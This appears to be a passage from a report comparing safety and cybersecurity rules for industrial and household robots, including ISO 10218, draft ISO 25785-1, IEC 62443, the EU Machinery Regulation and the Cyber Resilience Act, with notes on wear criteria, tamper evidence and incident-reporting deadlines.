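| ISO 10218:2025 | Instructions for inspection and maintenance | Protection of safety settings | Covered where it affects safety | Published |
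| ISO 25785-1 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Draft |
| IEC 62443 | Not covered | Checks that updates are genuine | Main subject | Published |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Durable parts, inspections, replacement criteria | Record of versions and changes | Protection and evidence | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not covered | Security updates | Main subject | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 |

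ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about the regulation of humanoids, the second part now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the force limits.

ISO 10218 suits an arm bolted to the floor better than a robot on legs. BSI, the British standards body, points out that it does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Humanoid Liability estimates that the final version will appear in 2027.

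Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The draft leaves out household robots, military robots, wearable robots, and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would cover a humanoid that carries boxes in a closed warehouse, but not the same machine in a home kitchen. A planned second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

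IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. A high level does not show that a robot's brakes work. The series includes requirements for logins, for checking that updates are genuine, and for start-up checks. Under the series, system designers also divide a network into zones and control the traffic between them. On the kitchen arm, the safety controller would be in one zone and the VLA's computer in another, so that a break-in through the Wi-Fi would not reach both.

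### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive that EU countries have applied since 2009. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Countries may not block the sale of machines that met the old directive and were on the market before 20 January 2027, so the new requirements will reach existing fleets slowly.

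The regulation requires materials that can withstand fatigue, ageing, corrosion and abrasion in the environment the maker expects. The instructions must give the type and frequency of the inspections that safety requires. Where appropriate, they must also list the parts that wear out and explain how to tell when to replace them. For a robot hand, the criterion might be a number of grips or a limit on how slack a tendon may become. Robot companies have published very little of this information so far. Because the requirement concerns safety, a maker might argue that it doesn't apply to a hand that would only drop light packages when worn.

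The maker must also protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and design the controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. The robot must identify its safety software on request and collect evidence of changes to its software or settings. That evidence could help an owner tell a worn gear from an altered setting, if an intruder can't erase it. The regulation also requires a five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions, but only so that the maker can prove compliance to the authorities.

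How strict these requirements are will depend on how terms such as "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" are interpreted. For example, once the key that Unitree's robots shared was public, a maker could hardly have called an attack with it unforeseeable. Nemko, a testing and certification company, reports that a European standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, is still in development, so makers have little official guidance on what counts as adequate.

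Some updates could count as building a new machine. If someone changes a robot in a way its maker did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard that calls for significant new protection, they have to assess the robot's safety again. A factory that installs a different VLA might therefore take on some of the maker's duties. If independent limits already keep the arm safe whatever the VLA commands, a new VLA is less likely to require new protection.

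The regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". These machines must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operator may change the safety limits in a dangerous way while the machine is learning. It is unclear whether a VLA counts as self-evolving if nobody trains it further after the sale. Joint limits can easily keep a robot within its movement space, but it is much harder to keep a robot to a defined task when people buy it because it can follow almost any instruction.

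The AI Act, a separate EU law, would have added its own requirements for AI that performs a safety function. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed this for machines. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace risks.

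The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so being part of a machine is not enough. A camera model that stops the arm when it detects a person would qualify, but the VLA that moves the arm probably would not. This gives makers a reason to keep the VLA out of the safety function, which is good engineering. However, it could also mean that the strictest rules don't cover the VLA's dangerous decisions, such as putting boiling water above a child.

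In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, so that makers would not have to go through compliance twice (CECIMO, *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*). The Commission does not appear to have agreed, since *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, by the Swedish research institute RISE, still includes cybersecurity among the requirements that apply from 20 January 2027.

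The regulation excludes many household appliances, which other EU product laws cover. A robot vacuum is probably among the excluded appliances. A kitchen arm or a household humanoid is harder to classify, and its classification determines whether the rules on wear and tampering apply to it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products in general, so it should apply to connected household robots that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. From 11 December 2027, the main date given in Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, makers must build security into their products and provide security updates. They must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Agility assumes a five-year working life for its humanoids, but an industrial arm can easily last longer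 and still be in use when its updates end.

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within one month for a severe incident.

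*Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, notes that the reporting obligations also cover products that were on the market before the rest of the Act applies. They therefore cover robots already in homes and factories.

A researcher's demonstration does not by itself count as active exploitation, so most of the robot flaws made public so far might not have triggered a report. The unexplained computer on Hookii's message server would have come closer to requiring one. If Hookii had found after 11 September that an intruder was using the default password to control customers' mowers, it would have had 24 hours to send the first warning. But the duty to report starts only when the maker becomes aware of the problem.
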